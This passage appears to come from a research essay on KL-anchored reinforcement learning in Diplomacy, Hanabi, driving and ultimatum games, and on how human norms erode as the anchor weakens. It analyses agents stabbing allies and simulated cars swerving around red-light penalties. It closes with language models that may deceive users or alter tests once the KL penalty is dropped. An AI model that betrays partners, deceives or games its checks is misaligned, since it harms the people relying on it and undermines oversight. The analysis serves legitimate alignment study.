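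In one experiment, ten agents crossed a grid of roads to reach their goals, each seeing only its surroundings. Separate runs of ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents scored well with their training partners but worse with partners from the other convention. Self-play augmented with a few observations per agent learned the correct side and came close to the score of agents that had trained together, but cloning from the same observations did not.

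The method also worked in a game of navigation and communication and in a version of the Stag Hunt, where hunters do best by going after a stag together but lose out by trying it alone. Ordinary self-play rarely settled on the risky joint hunt. The augmented agents learned it when the observations included it, so a little data can lead agents to a convention they would rarely find on their own.

The partners in these experiments were other trained agents that followed a stable convention by design. Agents earned more by matching that convention, so the reward alone explains why they kept to it. Diplomacy is a harder case because its human players rely on conventions but also have reasons to betray one another.

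### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that an agent was present but not which country it controlled. The organizers paid them by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude.

Two of the agents were the versions of Diplodocus already described, Diplodocus-Low (trained with λ as low as 10⁻⁴) and Diplodocus-High (no lower than 10⁻²). BRBot trained against six copies of the cloned human policy and learned whatever worked best against them, with no penalty for departing from that policy itself. DORA trained from scratch, only against itself. Each agent played 50 games. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength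 of the opposition and the country each player was assigned.

| Agent | Human data in training | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor for all players | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor for all players | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Cloned opponents only | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA scored slightly below the one-seventh (about 14 percent) expected of an average player, although the same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. The 14-point gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot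 or show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

The tournament is good evidence that agents need some knowledge of people to play well with them, but much weaker evidence that anchoring in particular helps. BRBot did nearly as well by learning to respond to human habits without being anchored to them. The anchored agents had a clearer lead in games among artificial players, where they scored 29 and 28 percent and BRBot scored 18, with standard errors of 1 point. But most of those opponents were built around cloned human policies, so the anchored agents may not have the same lead when playing with people.

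DNVI, another agent in those games, is a direct test of the selection argument. It is one of the agents that started from human play and drifted away from it in self-play that did not penalize the drift. A human starting point was enough in the two-driver example, but DNVI scored only 15 percent, about half as much as the anchored agents. This suggests that self-interest does not preserve all of the human way of playing Diplomacy. Some of the drift may also be accidental, as an agent moves between habits that score almost equally.

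Agents in the tournament could have spared their allies only to avoid revenge. Each game could end at random, with a 20 percent chance per game year from 1909 to 1912 and 40 percent from 1913. Players knew these odds but not the actual end date, and the agents had trained with the same odds. (A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.) Under these rules, a player who betrayed an ally would usually face at least another year of possible revenge. No game had an announced last turn, which would have shown whether agents still spared their allies when revenge was impossible.

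### What three experts saw

Scores are weak evidence of whether people could trust the agents. The closest evidence comes from three expert players who reviewed tournament games for Bakhtin and colleagues without knowing which agent had played in them. Each expert reviewed 28 games, seven per agent with one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games. They answered questions about each agent's strength and ability to cooperate, and named the agent they would most like to work with.

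| Agent | Expert 1 on cooperation | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Tries, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |
| BRBot | Capable, but signals far too much | Poor | Poor |
| Diplodocus-High | Low | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |

DORA made some sensible support orders, but Expert 1 thought it failed to account for vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. In another, as France, it attacked Italy, its only ally. Expert 3 saw it attack too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. DORA had trained only with copies of itself, which choose whatever they estimate will score best. A person who has been betrayed may retaliate even at a loss, but this can deter an agent only if the agent expects it. Human data can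 therefore make an agent more trustworthy by helping it better predict revenge, without giving it any objection to betrayal.

BRBot sent friendly signals to nearly everyone, sometimes through what Expert 1 called ridiculous orders. Expert 1 said players learn nothing from an offer to work with everyone, and called the signaling superficial because BRBot was still inclined to stab given the chance. Expert 3 noticed support orders that seemed to invite other players to take BRBot's own centers. BRBot had learned that support orders make cloned players friendlier, but its signals did not reliably predict what it would do next. A purely strategic player might use the convention in the same way.

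Diplodocus-High divided the experts most. Expert 2 praised its discipline in letting weak allies survive when its adjacent units could easily have stabbed them. This is much like Italy sparing Trieste. Expert 1, who saw other games, found the agent very self-interested and called it the least attractive partner of the four. Expert 3 thought it signaled well but kept proposing the same alliance to players who had already refused or were attacking it.

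The restraint that Expert 2 saw has several possible sources. The penalty has almost no direct effect on the agent's moves after the first turn. The agent's network may have learned that stabbing a weak neighbor tends to go badly among human-like players, which would be strategic compliance. The agent also considers only the orders its network proposes, so it will rarely stab if the network rarely proposes a stab, which would be closer to imitation. An agent that held a norm of restraint would play the same way in these games, and nothing in the reviews favors that explanation over the other two.

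Expert 1 liked Diplodocus-Low best as a partner but noticed that it seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, so it sometimes undid careful signaling before the alliance had become useful. This fits the algorithm, which solves a new small game from the current position each turn and is rewarded for supply centers but not for loyalty to allies. But Diplodocus-High works the same way during play, and Expert 3 complained that it kept its preferred alliances for too long. Any real difference between the two must come from the networks they learned in training.

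Seven games are enough to reveal a habit that recurs turn after turn, such as BRBot's constant signaling, but too few to measure how often an agent does something rare. If an expert saw no betrayals by an agent in seven games, the agent could still betray someone in up to about 35 percent of its games, at 95 percent confidence. If all three experts saw none in their combined 21 games, the limit would still be about 13 percent. The experts also saw different games, so their disagreement about Diplodocus-High could reflect differences in how it behaved or in what they value in a partner. Two of the three experts most wanted to work with Diplodocus-Low and the other with Diplodocus-High, so all of them preferred an anchored agent to BRBot and DORA.

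### Hanabi with live partners

Hanabi players share one score, so they have no incentive to betray each other. In the two-player game, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The pair must play cards of five colors in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points, and losing three lives reduces the score to zero. Players have a limited supply of hints, and each hint may name only a color or a number. Partners therefore rely on conventions that give a hint extra meaning, such as that the card it points to is safe to play now.

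Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, cloned a human policy from about 235,000 games on BoardGameArena. They used anchored search to turn it into a range of simulated partners, some close to ordinary human play and others stronger. They then trained an agent to play well with these partners, anchoring it to the cloned policy with a small penalty for departing from it. During play, the agent also searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes. For comparison, they trained a second agent to play as well as possible with the cloned policy, with no anchor.

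In the first experiment, 56 volunteers of mixed ability each played one game with the anchored agent, one with the unanchored agent and one with a human expert, all under random names. They averaged 17.2 points with the anchored agent, 16.7 with the unanchored one and 14.5 with the human experts. The standard errors are all around 1.3 or more, so the scores with the two agents are indistinguishable. The low scores with human experts show how much performance depends on shared conventions. When the volunteers were themselves experts, they averaged 23.1 with a human expert but only 19.3 with the anchored agent and 16.9 with the unanchored one.

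Hu and colleagues suggest that serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play on other websites, so their habits are rare in the training data. Anchoring an agent gives it the conventions of the people who supplied the records, which may differ from those of the people it later plays with.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents, and were told which one they were playing with. Over more than 110 games with each agent, they averaged 22.2 points with the anchored agent and 21.2 with the unanchored one (p = 0.097). They reached a perfect score in 31.9 percent of games with the anchored agent and 22.5 percent with the other (p = 0.058). Both differences favor anchoring, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The anchored agent also had better simulated partners and a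 search procedure that the other lacked, and the researchers lacked the resources to test each part separately.

Anchoring may help here because an agent that only seeks the best response can learn tricks that work on a network but confuse people. The unanchored agent averaged 23.2 points with the cloned policy, and Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that it was exploiting its partner's flaws. A penalty for unusual moves discourages these tricks. But Hanabi tests only conventions, and cannot show what an agent would do if it could gain at its partner's expense.

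### Thirty minutes of human driving

The driving study by Cornelisse and colleagues tests how much human data it takes to select a convention. Their agents trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Each agent then controlled one car in 10,000 new traffic scenes while everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it.

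| Measure | No anchor | 30-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Average distance ahead of or behind the human driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Average distance to either side of the human path | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |

Beyond 30 minutes, more driving data hardly helped. The at-fault rate was 1.4 percent with ten minutes of driving, 0.7 percent with 30 minutes, 0.6 percent with three hours and 0.8 percent with 30 hours. A system that learned mainly by imitation needed far more data, and its rate fell from 12.5 percent with 30 minutes to 1.6 percent with 52 days. This fits the selection argument, because telling two conventions apart takes much less data than learning to drive from examples. The agent learned most of its skill from self-play and took its style from the anchor, which was itself a very poor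 driver. When the 30-minute anchor controlled every car, only 28 percent of them reached their goals without a collision or leaving the road, compared with 97 percent for the agent anchored to it.

The anchored agent's remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in the car's speed in each at-fault collision, since the size of that change is a good predictor of injury. The average change was 2.1 meters per second for the unanchored agent and 1.8 for the anchored agent, and the largest changes were 14.8 and 7.4. Changes above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, made up 23.3 percent of the unanchored agent's collisions and 2.0 percent of the anchored agent's.

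In the videos, the anchored agents left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded more at intersections, while the unanchored ones drove fast and squeezed through narrow openings. The anchored agents took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, and the unanchored ones took 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the unanchored agents' speed to discounting in reinforcement learning, which makes an early arrival worth more than a late one.

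This patience is different from keeping to one side of the road. Training discounted rewards by 1 percent every tenth of a second, so a goal worth 1 is worth about 0.68 at 3.8 seconds and 0.53 at 6.4 seconds, and the slower agent gives up roughly 0.15 of reward per trip. Collisions during self-play fell from 1.0 to 0.2 percent, which recovers no more than about 0.02. By this rough estimate, the reward does not make up for the slower pace, and the penalty has to sustain it. The agents drive patiently because people do, so imitation is the best description. Some of the yielding may be strategic, since an agent loses a point for a collision, but the researchers did not separate the cases in which going first would have been safe.

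On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent for agents with at least 30 minutes of human data, and to 4.9 percent for agents without an anchor. Some of these collisions were almost unavoidable because a recorded car cut sharply into the agent's lane. The researchers also ran these scenes with cars that follow a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Anchoring helped less in these runs, and the three-hour anchor made almost no difference. The rate was 3.8 percent without an anchor, 2.8 percent with the 30-minute anchor and 3.6 percent with the three-hour anchor.

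All of these tests used recordings of human drivers, not live ones. A recorded driver cannot brake for the agent, wave it through or get angry, so the tests measure how well the agent fits around fixed human movements. An agent can learn to do this without an anchor. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly among recorded drivers had at-fault rates of only 0.2 to 0.3 percent in that setting, though they did worse when driving with copies of themselves. As with BRBot, learning to respond to people can produce much of the behavior that anchoring does.

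### A stronger anchor, and none at all

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model trained on the full collection of human driving records that takes the whole scene as input. The agents observe only their own surroundings and are trained with a KL penalty whose terms are in the same order as in the Diplomacy agents' penalty. The researchers also tried rewarding each action according to its probability under the human model.

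Their agents scored 0.741 on a standard realism measure that compares simulated traffic with recorded human driving. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, and the best imitation model scored 0.766. The KL penalty accounted for most of the gain over self-play. Adding it to the basic reward raised the score from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding the reward for probable actions instead gave 0.69. When the researchers replaced the anchor with a much weaker model that scored 0.64, their agents still scored 0.73. Like the 30-minute anchor, the weaker model only had to move the agents toward human driving.

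The realism score is a poor measure of norms, however, because it is based on how closely an agent matches the recordings, even where they are wrong. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot and an agent that safely drove straight on lost points. They also note that where sensor errors made a recorded car appear to crash or leave the road, agents scored higher if they did the same.

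GIGAFLOW, a driving system from 2025, by contrast used no human driving data. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a later system for training cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, calls it the closest precedent for learning to drive without demonstrations. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW's designers tuned nine separate reward terms and varied the simulated world in several ways to get natural, cautious driving. The system reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents in self-play.

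Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The reward covered reaching waypoints, avoiding collisions, staying near the center of the lane, driving comfortably and stopping at red lights. They also penalized driving against the direction of the lane, so their agents got the rule about which side of the road to use from the reward, whereas an anchored agent would have learned it from records of human driving.

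The cars were not rewarded for stopping at stop signs, because most of the corresponding lines in Tartu mark places to yield. The researchers reviewed 117 stop-sign violations on another simulator's roads. In 62 percent of them, there was no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24 percent, the car did yield, but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14 percent were dangerous. The cars had learned to give way when they might otherwise crash, and they mostly ignored the sign when the road was clear. This strategic compliance emerged without human data, so yielding at a busy intersection is weak evidence that an anchored agent has absorbed a human norm.

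The simulator did penalize running red lights, but only when a car crossed the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the intersection. In 16 percent of 110 red-light violations, the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and going around the end of the line. Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights with what Sisask and colleagues believe was a similar reward, and they could not explain the difference. Human drivers almost never go around a stop line, but an anchor that averages over human actions, as in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, would do little to prevent the maneuver.

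An empty intersection with a stop sign would be a useful test for an anchored driver, because nobody is there to hit or to retaliate. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents could not take this test, because their inputs describe nearby road users, lanes, lines and road edges, but not signs or traffic lights. The agents can therefore stop for a red light only by responding to the cars around them.

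## What happens to costly norms as the coefficient falls or the stakes rise

An anchored driver gives up a few seconds by yielding, but other norms can require an agent to give up much more. Unless someone can retaliate, only the KL penalty gives the agent a reason to follow such a norm. The strength of the penalty depends on the coefficient λ, which designers often lower to get better results. The gain from breaking the norm also varies by situation. Small worked examples show how quickly an agent abandons a norm as λ falls or the gain rises.

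### An ultimatum game without rejections

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a pot of money, and if the responder rejects the division, neither gets anything. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) puts the average offer in industrialized societies at 40 to 50 percent of the pot. Responders tend to see offers below 20 to 30 percent as unfair and often reject them.

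Suppose instead that the responder will accept anything, and the proposer knows it. The pot is 10, and human proposers offer 5, 3 or 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, keeping 5, 7 or 9. An anchored agent multiplies each of these probabilities by exp(u/λ), where u is the amount it keeps, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 2 the products are 7.3, 9.9 and 9.0, so the agent makes the even offer 28 percent of the time.

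| Proposer | Offers 5 | Offers 3 | Offers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Agent, λ = 10 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Agent, λ = 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Agent, λ = 1 | 7% | 27% | 66% |

No value of the coefficient λ makes the agent fairer than the people it learned from. The people in the records faced the same temptation to keep more of the pot, and some gave in, so the human probabilities already reflect it. The agent starts from those probabilities and then shifts them further toward keeping more, because keeping more also raises its own reward.

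### Why higher stakes act like a lower coefficient

If every reward is multiplied by a constant c, the anchored agent's objective becomes

c · u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ) = c · [ u(π) − (λ/c) · KL(π‖τ) ].

The c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the agent acts as if the stakes had stayed the same and λ had been divided by c. With a pot of 100 and λ = 10, it makes the even offer 7 percent of the time, the same as with a pot of 10 and λ = 1. The larger pot removes most of the agent's fairness even though λ hasn't changed.

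Designers can avoid part of this problem by measuring rewards on a fixed scale. Diplomacy scores always lie between 0 and 1, so a cash prize for the winner would not affect an agent that maximizes its score. But the stakes also vary within a game. One betrayal may be worth a thousandth of a point and another a tenth, and the same λ applies to both. Rescaling each decision separately would keep the agent near the human frequencies no matter how much it could gain, but it would also stop the agent from reacting more strongly when it has a good reason to depart from habit, such as avoiding a serious crash.

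A better anchor could use the size of the pot to predict how people behave. That would help if people become more careful or more generous when more is at stake. But it would require records of people facing large stakes, and the agent would still multiply the predicted probabilities by exp(u/λ).

### A proposer who dislikes being ahead

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple model of fairness in 1999. A player who receives x while the other receives y has the utility

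x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. The penalty in the fruit-picking experiment had the same form as the β term.

Suppose a proposer with β = 0.6 is splitting a pot of 10. Keeping 5 is worth 5. Keeping 7 leaves the proposer 4 ahead, so it is worth 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6, and keeping 9 is worth 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2. The proposer therefore offers an even split. With a pot of 100, the same shares are worth 50, 46 and 42, so the offer is still even. Beyond an even split, keeping one more unit raises the proposer's share by 1 and the gap by 2, so it changes utility by 1 − 2β. This is negative if β is above 0.5, so the proposer never wants more than half, whatever the size of the pot.

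Putting this utility into the anchored agent's reward reverses the effect of lowering λ. The agent then makes the even offer 61 percent of the time at λ = 10 and 71 percent at λ = 1. A lower λ weakens a norm that exists only in the anchor but strengthens one that the designers wrote into the reward. Researchers could therefore find out where an agent's fairness comes from by lowering λ and checking whether even offers become more or less common.

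The model is too neat to describe people in general. When β is below 0.5, the proposer keeps the whole pot at any stakes, so the model never produces an offer of 30 percent, which real proposers do make. It also leaves out what the players expect of each other, which matters for a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. It does show that a preference for fairness can, in principle, hold however much money it costs. Economists have tested whether people's own preferences hold by raising the stakes.

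### What people do when the stakes rise

Since the responder in the example accepts everything, the closest experiment is the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Larney and colleagues cite an earlier review in which dictators gave 28 percent of the money on average and gave nothing 36 percent of the time. Their meta-analysis combined 31 comparisons of high and low stakes, with 3,233 participants playing for real money. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the average offers divided by the standard deviation.

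In the 18 dictator-game comparisons, people offered a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher (d = 0.145, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.27). The effect seemed to grow with the difference in stakes. Larney and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a d of about 0.2 when the stakes rise tenfold and 0.44 when they rise a hundredfold. The slope is uncertain because it was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045). One Bangladeshi study, with a hundredfold difference in stakes and 45 people in each version, found a very large effect when players gave money and none when they took it.

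The anchored agent's offers change far more than people's do. When the pot grows from 10 to 100 at λ = 10, its average offer drops from 38 to 18 percent of the pot, a d of about 1.5. At λ = 100, the same rise gives a d of only about 0.1, so the agent would look at least as steady as people, but a further tenfold rise would again produce a d of about 1.5. A test at modest stakes could therefore miss the problem, and the median high-stakes condition in the dictator games was only $20.

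Some evidence suggests that people who share equally are especially likely to keep doing so as the stakes rise. In *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, experimenters asked people to commit a fraction of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize to charity before the draw, with about 170 people at each level. The fraction donated fell as the prize grew. Almost nobody gave away all of a large prize, though giving everything was the most common choice in earlier experiments of this kind. But people still gave about 20 percent of €1,000, and the number who gave half barely changed. The people who gave half behaved much like the proposer with β = 0.6. It is easier to promise money before the draw than to give away money in hand, so they may be less steady than the experiment suggests.

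Trust games show a similar pattern. One player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. In *Does stake size matter in trust games*, a study in rural Bangladesh, the share that people sent fell as the stakes rose, but most still sent and returned substantial fractions even when the stakes were very large.

People become less generous as generosity gets more expensive, so an agent that did the same would not show that it lacked a norm. The anchored agent differs in its rate of decline. Its odds of making an even offer fall exponentially as the stakes rise, while people's generosity mostly declines gradually.

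### When responders can say no

In an ordinary ultimatum game, the threat of rejection gives even a selfish proposer a reason to be fair. Stakes had almost no effect on offers in the meta-analysis's 13 ultimatum comparisons (d = 0.02). Larney and colleagues suggest that proposers fear rejection more as the pot grows, which offsets the greater expense of a fair offer. However, the difference in the effect of stakes between the two games is not statistically significant.

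Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia with pots of up to three times the participants' monthly spending. At higher stakes, responders were just as willing to reject a given percentage offer, and proposers became slightly less selfish. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), raised the pot from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in Northeast India where a day's wage was about 100 rupees. Because people seldom make very low offers, the researchers designed the experiment to encourage such offers.

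Andersen and colleagues found that responders were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high. An outline of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports that proposers offered a smaller share each time the stakes rose. Responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers when the pot was worth about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was worth about a year's. With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could be as high as about 21 percent, but a large drop is still likely.

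Large stakes can weaken the anchor and also remove the threat of rejection that keeps some agents fair. Suppose the pot is 100, the coefficient λ is 10, and responders reject an offer of 30 a third of the time and an offer of 10 four times in five. The expected rewards are then 50 for the even offer, 47 for offering 30 and 18 for offering 10, and the agent makes the even offer 73 percent of the time. If responders instead reject only one unequal offer in 24, the agent makes the even offer 10 percent of the time.

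### A stab worth a hundredth of a point

The same arithmetic applies to betrayal in Diplomacy. Suppose people in some position stab an ally 2 percent of the time, and a stab would raise the agent's expected score by 0.01. Nobody would notice a gain this small in practice, because the Diplodocus agents' average scores over 50 tournament games had a standard error four times as large. The odds of a stab among people are 2 to 98, and the agent multiplies them by exp(0.01/λ).

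| λ | Factor on the odds | The agent stabs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1.1 | 2.2% of the time |
| 10⁻² | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 10⁻³ | 22,000 | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | more than 10⁴³ | practically always |

The change in behavior is abrupt. If people stab with probability p and the gain is g, the agent stabs half the time when λ equals g / ln[(1 − p)/p], which here is 0.01/3.89, or about 0.0026. When λ is a few times larger than that, the agent still looks loyal, and when λ is a few times smaller, it almost always stabs.

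A stronger human norm offers little protection, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of the odds. If people stabbed a tenth as often, 0.2 percent of the time, the threshold would fall only from 0.0026 to 0.0016, and an agent at λ = 10⁻³ would still stab 98 percent of the time. Even if people stabbed once in a million times, an agent would almost always stab at λ = 10⁻⁴, the value Diplodocus used to choose its own moves after the first turn.

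### How far retaliation protects the norm

Defenders of anchored agents can reply that 0.01 is arbitrary. The reward in the formula is the expected final score, which already includes the effects of the victim's response. If betrayal usually leads to a ruinous war, the agent has nothing to gain by it, and a low λ will make it more loyal than people are.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose a stab immediately gains a player 0.043, the value of the one-center stab calculated earlier, and retaliation the next year would lose the player 0.08. Under the Diplodocus tournament's rules for random endings, a player who stabbed late in the game had at most a 60 percent chance of facing another year, and so retaliation. At 60 percent, the net gain is 0.043 − 0.6 × 0.08 = −0.005. The table compares this case with three others, again assuming that people stab 2 percent of the time.

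| Situation | Net gain | λ = 10⁻¹ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another year is certain | −0.037 | 1.4% | 0.05% | almost never |
| Another year has a 60% chance | −0.005 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Same chance, but a weak ally whose revenge costs only 0.02 | 0.031 | 2.7% | 31% | almost always |
| Announced last turn | 0.043 | 3.0% | 60% | almost always |

At λ = 10⁻¹ the agent stays close to the human rate in every row. At λ = 10⁻³ it always follows the norm in the first two situations and breaks it in the other two. Strategic compliance predicts this pattern, because as the coefficient falls, imitation stops influencing the agent's choices and only the calculation of consequences remains.

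The reply fails most clearly on the last turn, since no one can retaliate after it. Weak allies are a less certain case because they can still be useful, for instance by keeping a stronger rival occupied. This may be one reason Diplodocus-High spared some of its weak neighbors.

Anonymity removes another form of retaliation. When players know one another, someone who betrays an ally in one game may find no allies in the next. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a significant part of Diplomacy is knowing how others play and using this to decide whom to trust. They kept the players anonymous so that people couldn't gang up on the agent. But revealing the names would not have made their agents more careful, because the reward covered only the current game and gave them no reason to avoid the losses a bad reputation would bring in later ones.

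The reply also requires the agent to predict retaliation accurately. The Diplomacy agents simulate one turn at a time, so later revenge affects their choices only through a network's estimate of the resulting position's value. An estimate that is too high by 0.01 makes almost no difference to the odds of betraying an ally at λ = 10⁻¹, but multiplies them by 22,000 at λ = 10⁻³. An agent with a low coefficient will therefore sometimes betray an ally when doing so is not in its interest.

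### What piKL's bound allows

Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL-hedge's distance from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. This limit loosens as λ falls: for Diplomacy scores, it rises from 10 nats at λ = 10⁻¹ to 1,000 nats at λ = 10⁻³.

These limits are too loose to rule out betrayal. An agent that always stabs where people do so 2 percent of the time is only ln 50, or 3.9 nats, from the anchor. If the other players' policies are fixed, the same argument works with D replaced by the largest difference in reward among the available actions, which gives a tighter limit. For the stab worth 0.01, the limit is 0.1 nats at λ = 10⁻¹, which keeps the stab rate below about 11 percent. At λ = 10⁻² it is 1 nat, which allows a rate of up to about 43 percent. Once λ falls below 0.01/3.9, the limit exceeds 3.9 nats and no longer rules out any stab rate. The agent in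 the example begins to stab more often than not at almost the same value of λ, 0.0026.

A second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, where the agents' average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, without the penalties. The approximation improves as λ gets smaller, so lowering the coefficient strengthens the guarantee of near-equilibrium play but weakens the guarantee that the agent resembles people. That is a reasonable trade in chess. Diplomacy has seven players, so the theorem does not apply, and lowering λ weakens the guarantee of resemblance without guaranteeing near-equilibrium play.

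### Move prediction at different coefficients

To measure how the coefficient affects human-likeness, Jacob and colleagues had their agents predict the orders in 226 recorded no-press games. Separately, each agent played 700 games against six copies of the cloned human policy. At λ = 10⁻¹, piKL-hedge predicted human orders about as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 10⁻³, it beat search without an anchor by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. Agents from earlier self-play research predicted people poorly. DORA, which used no human data, got 29.1 percent of orders right, and HumanDNVI-NPU, which started from human play, got 37.8 percent.

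These results support anchoring as a way to combine strength with human-likeness, but accuracy can stay the same while an agent becomes more likely to break a costly norm. In the stab example, reducing λ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² raises the agent's rate of betrayal from 2.2 to 5.3 percent. Its most probable order is still to leave the ally alone, so its accuracy in that position doesn't change. At 10⁻³ the most probable order becomes the stab, and the prediction is wrong 98 percent of the time, though such positions may be too rare to change average accuracy much.

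A lower coefficient can even make an agent more human-like by this measure. In chess, Jacob and colleagues added search to models of players at three levels and varied the strength of the anchor. For players rated about 1100, a fairly strong anchor predicted moves most accurately, at 51.3 percent, while the weakest reached only 47.4 percent. For players rated about 1900, a weaker anchor was best, raising accuracy from 53.2 percent without search to 54.3 percent. Strong players look further ahead, so an agent that pursues reward harder predicts them better. However, chess has no alliances to betray, so these results don't show which anchor strength would best preserve a norm.

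Designers also have an incentive to choose low values of λ. In a pool of eight Diplomacy agents, piKL-hedge at λ = 10⁻³ averaged 32.9 percent of the score, compared with 31.3 percent for a similar search with no anchor and 7.9 percent for the cloned policy. The first two differ by only 1.6 points, and each average has a standard error of 0.7 points. Almost all of the gain over the cloned policy came from searching for reward, and a team that judged its agents by their scores would have little reason to keep λ at 10⁻¹.

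### KL penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models have faced the same choice on a larger scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty that anchors the model to an earlier version of itself. That version learned from human writing and often from further training examples, so it only loosely models how people act. Developers use the penalty because the reward comes from a second network trained on human judgments, and that network's scores become unreliable when the model's answers move too far from those it was trained to judge.

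In 2025, several groups training models to reason weakened the penalty or abandoned it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly on whether its final answers were correct, setting the coefficient to 0.001 and replacing the anchor with the current model every 400 steps. Nvidia's *ProRL* kept a penalty but also reset the anchor periodically so that the anchor would not hold back further learning. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* dropped it too, on the grounds that a rule that checks answers stays reliable however much the model changes. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes adjusting the penalty's strength by subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better.

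Coefficients from these systems aren't directly comparable with those in Diplomacy, because the training methods rescale rewards and average the penalty over words or parts of words. Resetting the anchor has the same effect as lowering the coefficient, provided that each round of training reaches the best policy for its anchor and that policy becomes the next anchor. With the same rewards throughout, the first round gives τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), up to rescaling, and each later round multiplies this by exp(u(a)/λ) again. After n rounds, the result is τ(a) · exp(nu(a)/λ), which is what a coefficient of λ/n would have produced with the original anchor. In the stab example, a hundred rounds at λ = 10⁻¹ would take the agent from 2.2 percent to 99.8 percent, with no change in the stated coefficient. Real training rarely reaches the best policy in each round, so the drift would be slower.

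A model may keep some of what it learned from people even after the penalty is removed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on examples and found that, for the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning left the model closer to where it began and preserved more of its earlier abilities, even without an explicit penalty. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers and so tends toward solutions that were already fairly probable for it. That gives some protection to norms that the new reward doesn't affect, but much less to a norm that conflicts with the reward, because then every high-scoring solution may involve breaking it.

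The developers who dropped the penalty wanted to improve reasoning, and their arguments are sound for that purpose. A rule that checks a mathematical answer stays reliable as the model changes. But the rule checks only the answer, so a model that reached it by misleading a user or altering a test would receive the same reward. If the anchor was the only thing discouraging such behavior, removing it leaves nothing in the objective to discourage it.

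## Deception carried over from human play

A high coefficient helps preserve people's bad habits as well as their norms. People sometimes lie when they negotiate in Diplomacy, and an agent that matched their messages closely would lie about as often. The main evidence comes from Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the full game, including private negotiations.

### What people do and what they endorse

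People often fall short of standards they would defend. A driver who tailgates may still blame others for tailgating. An anchor policy trained on records of such drivers learns how often they tailgate, but not that they object to it.

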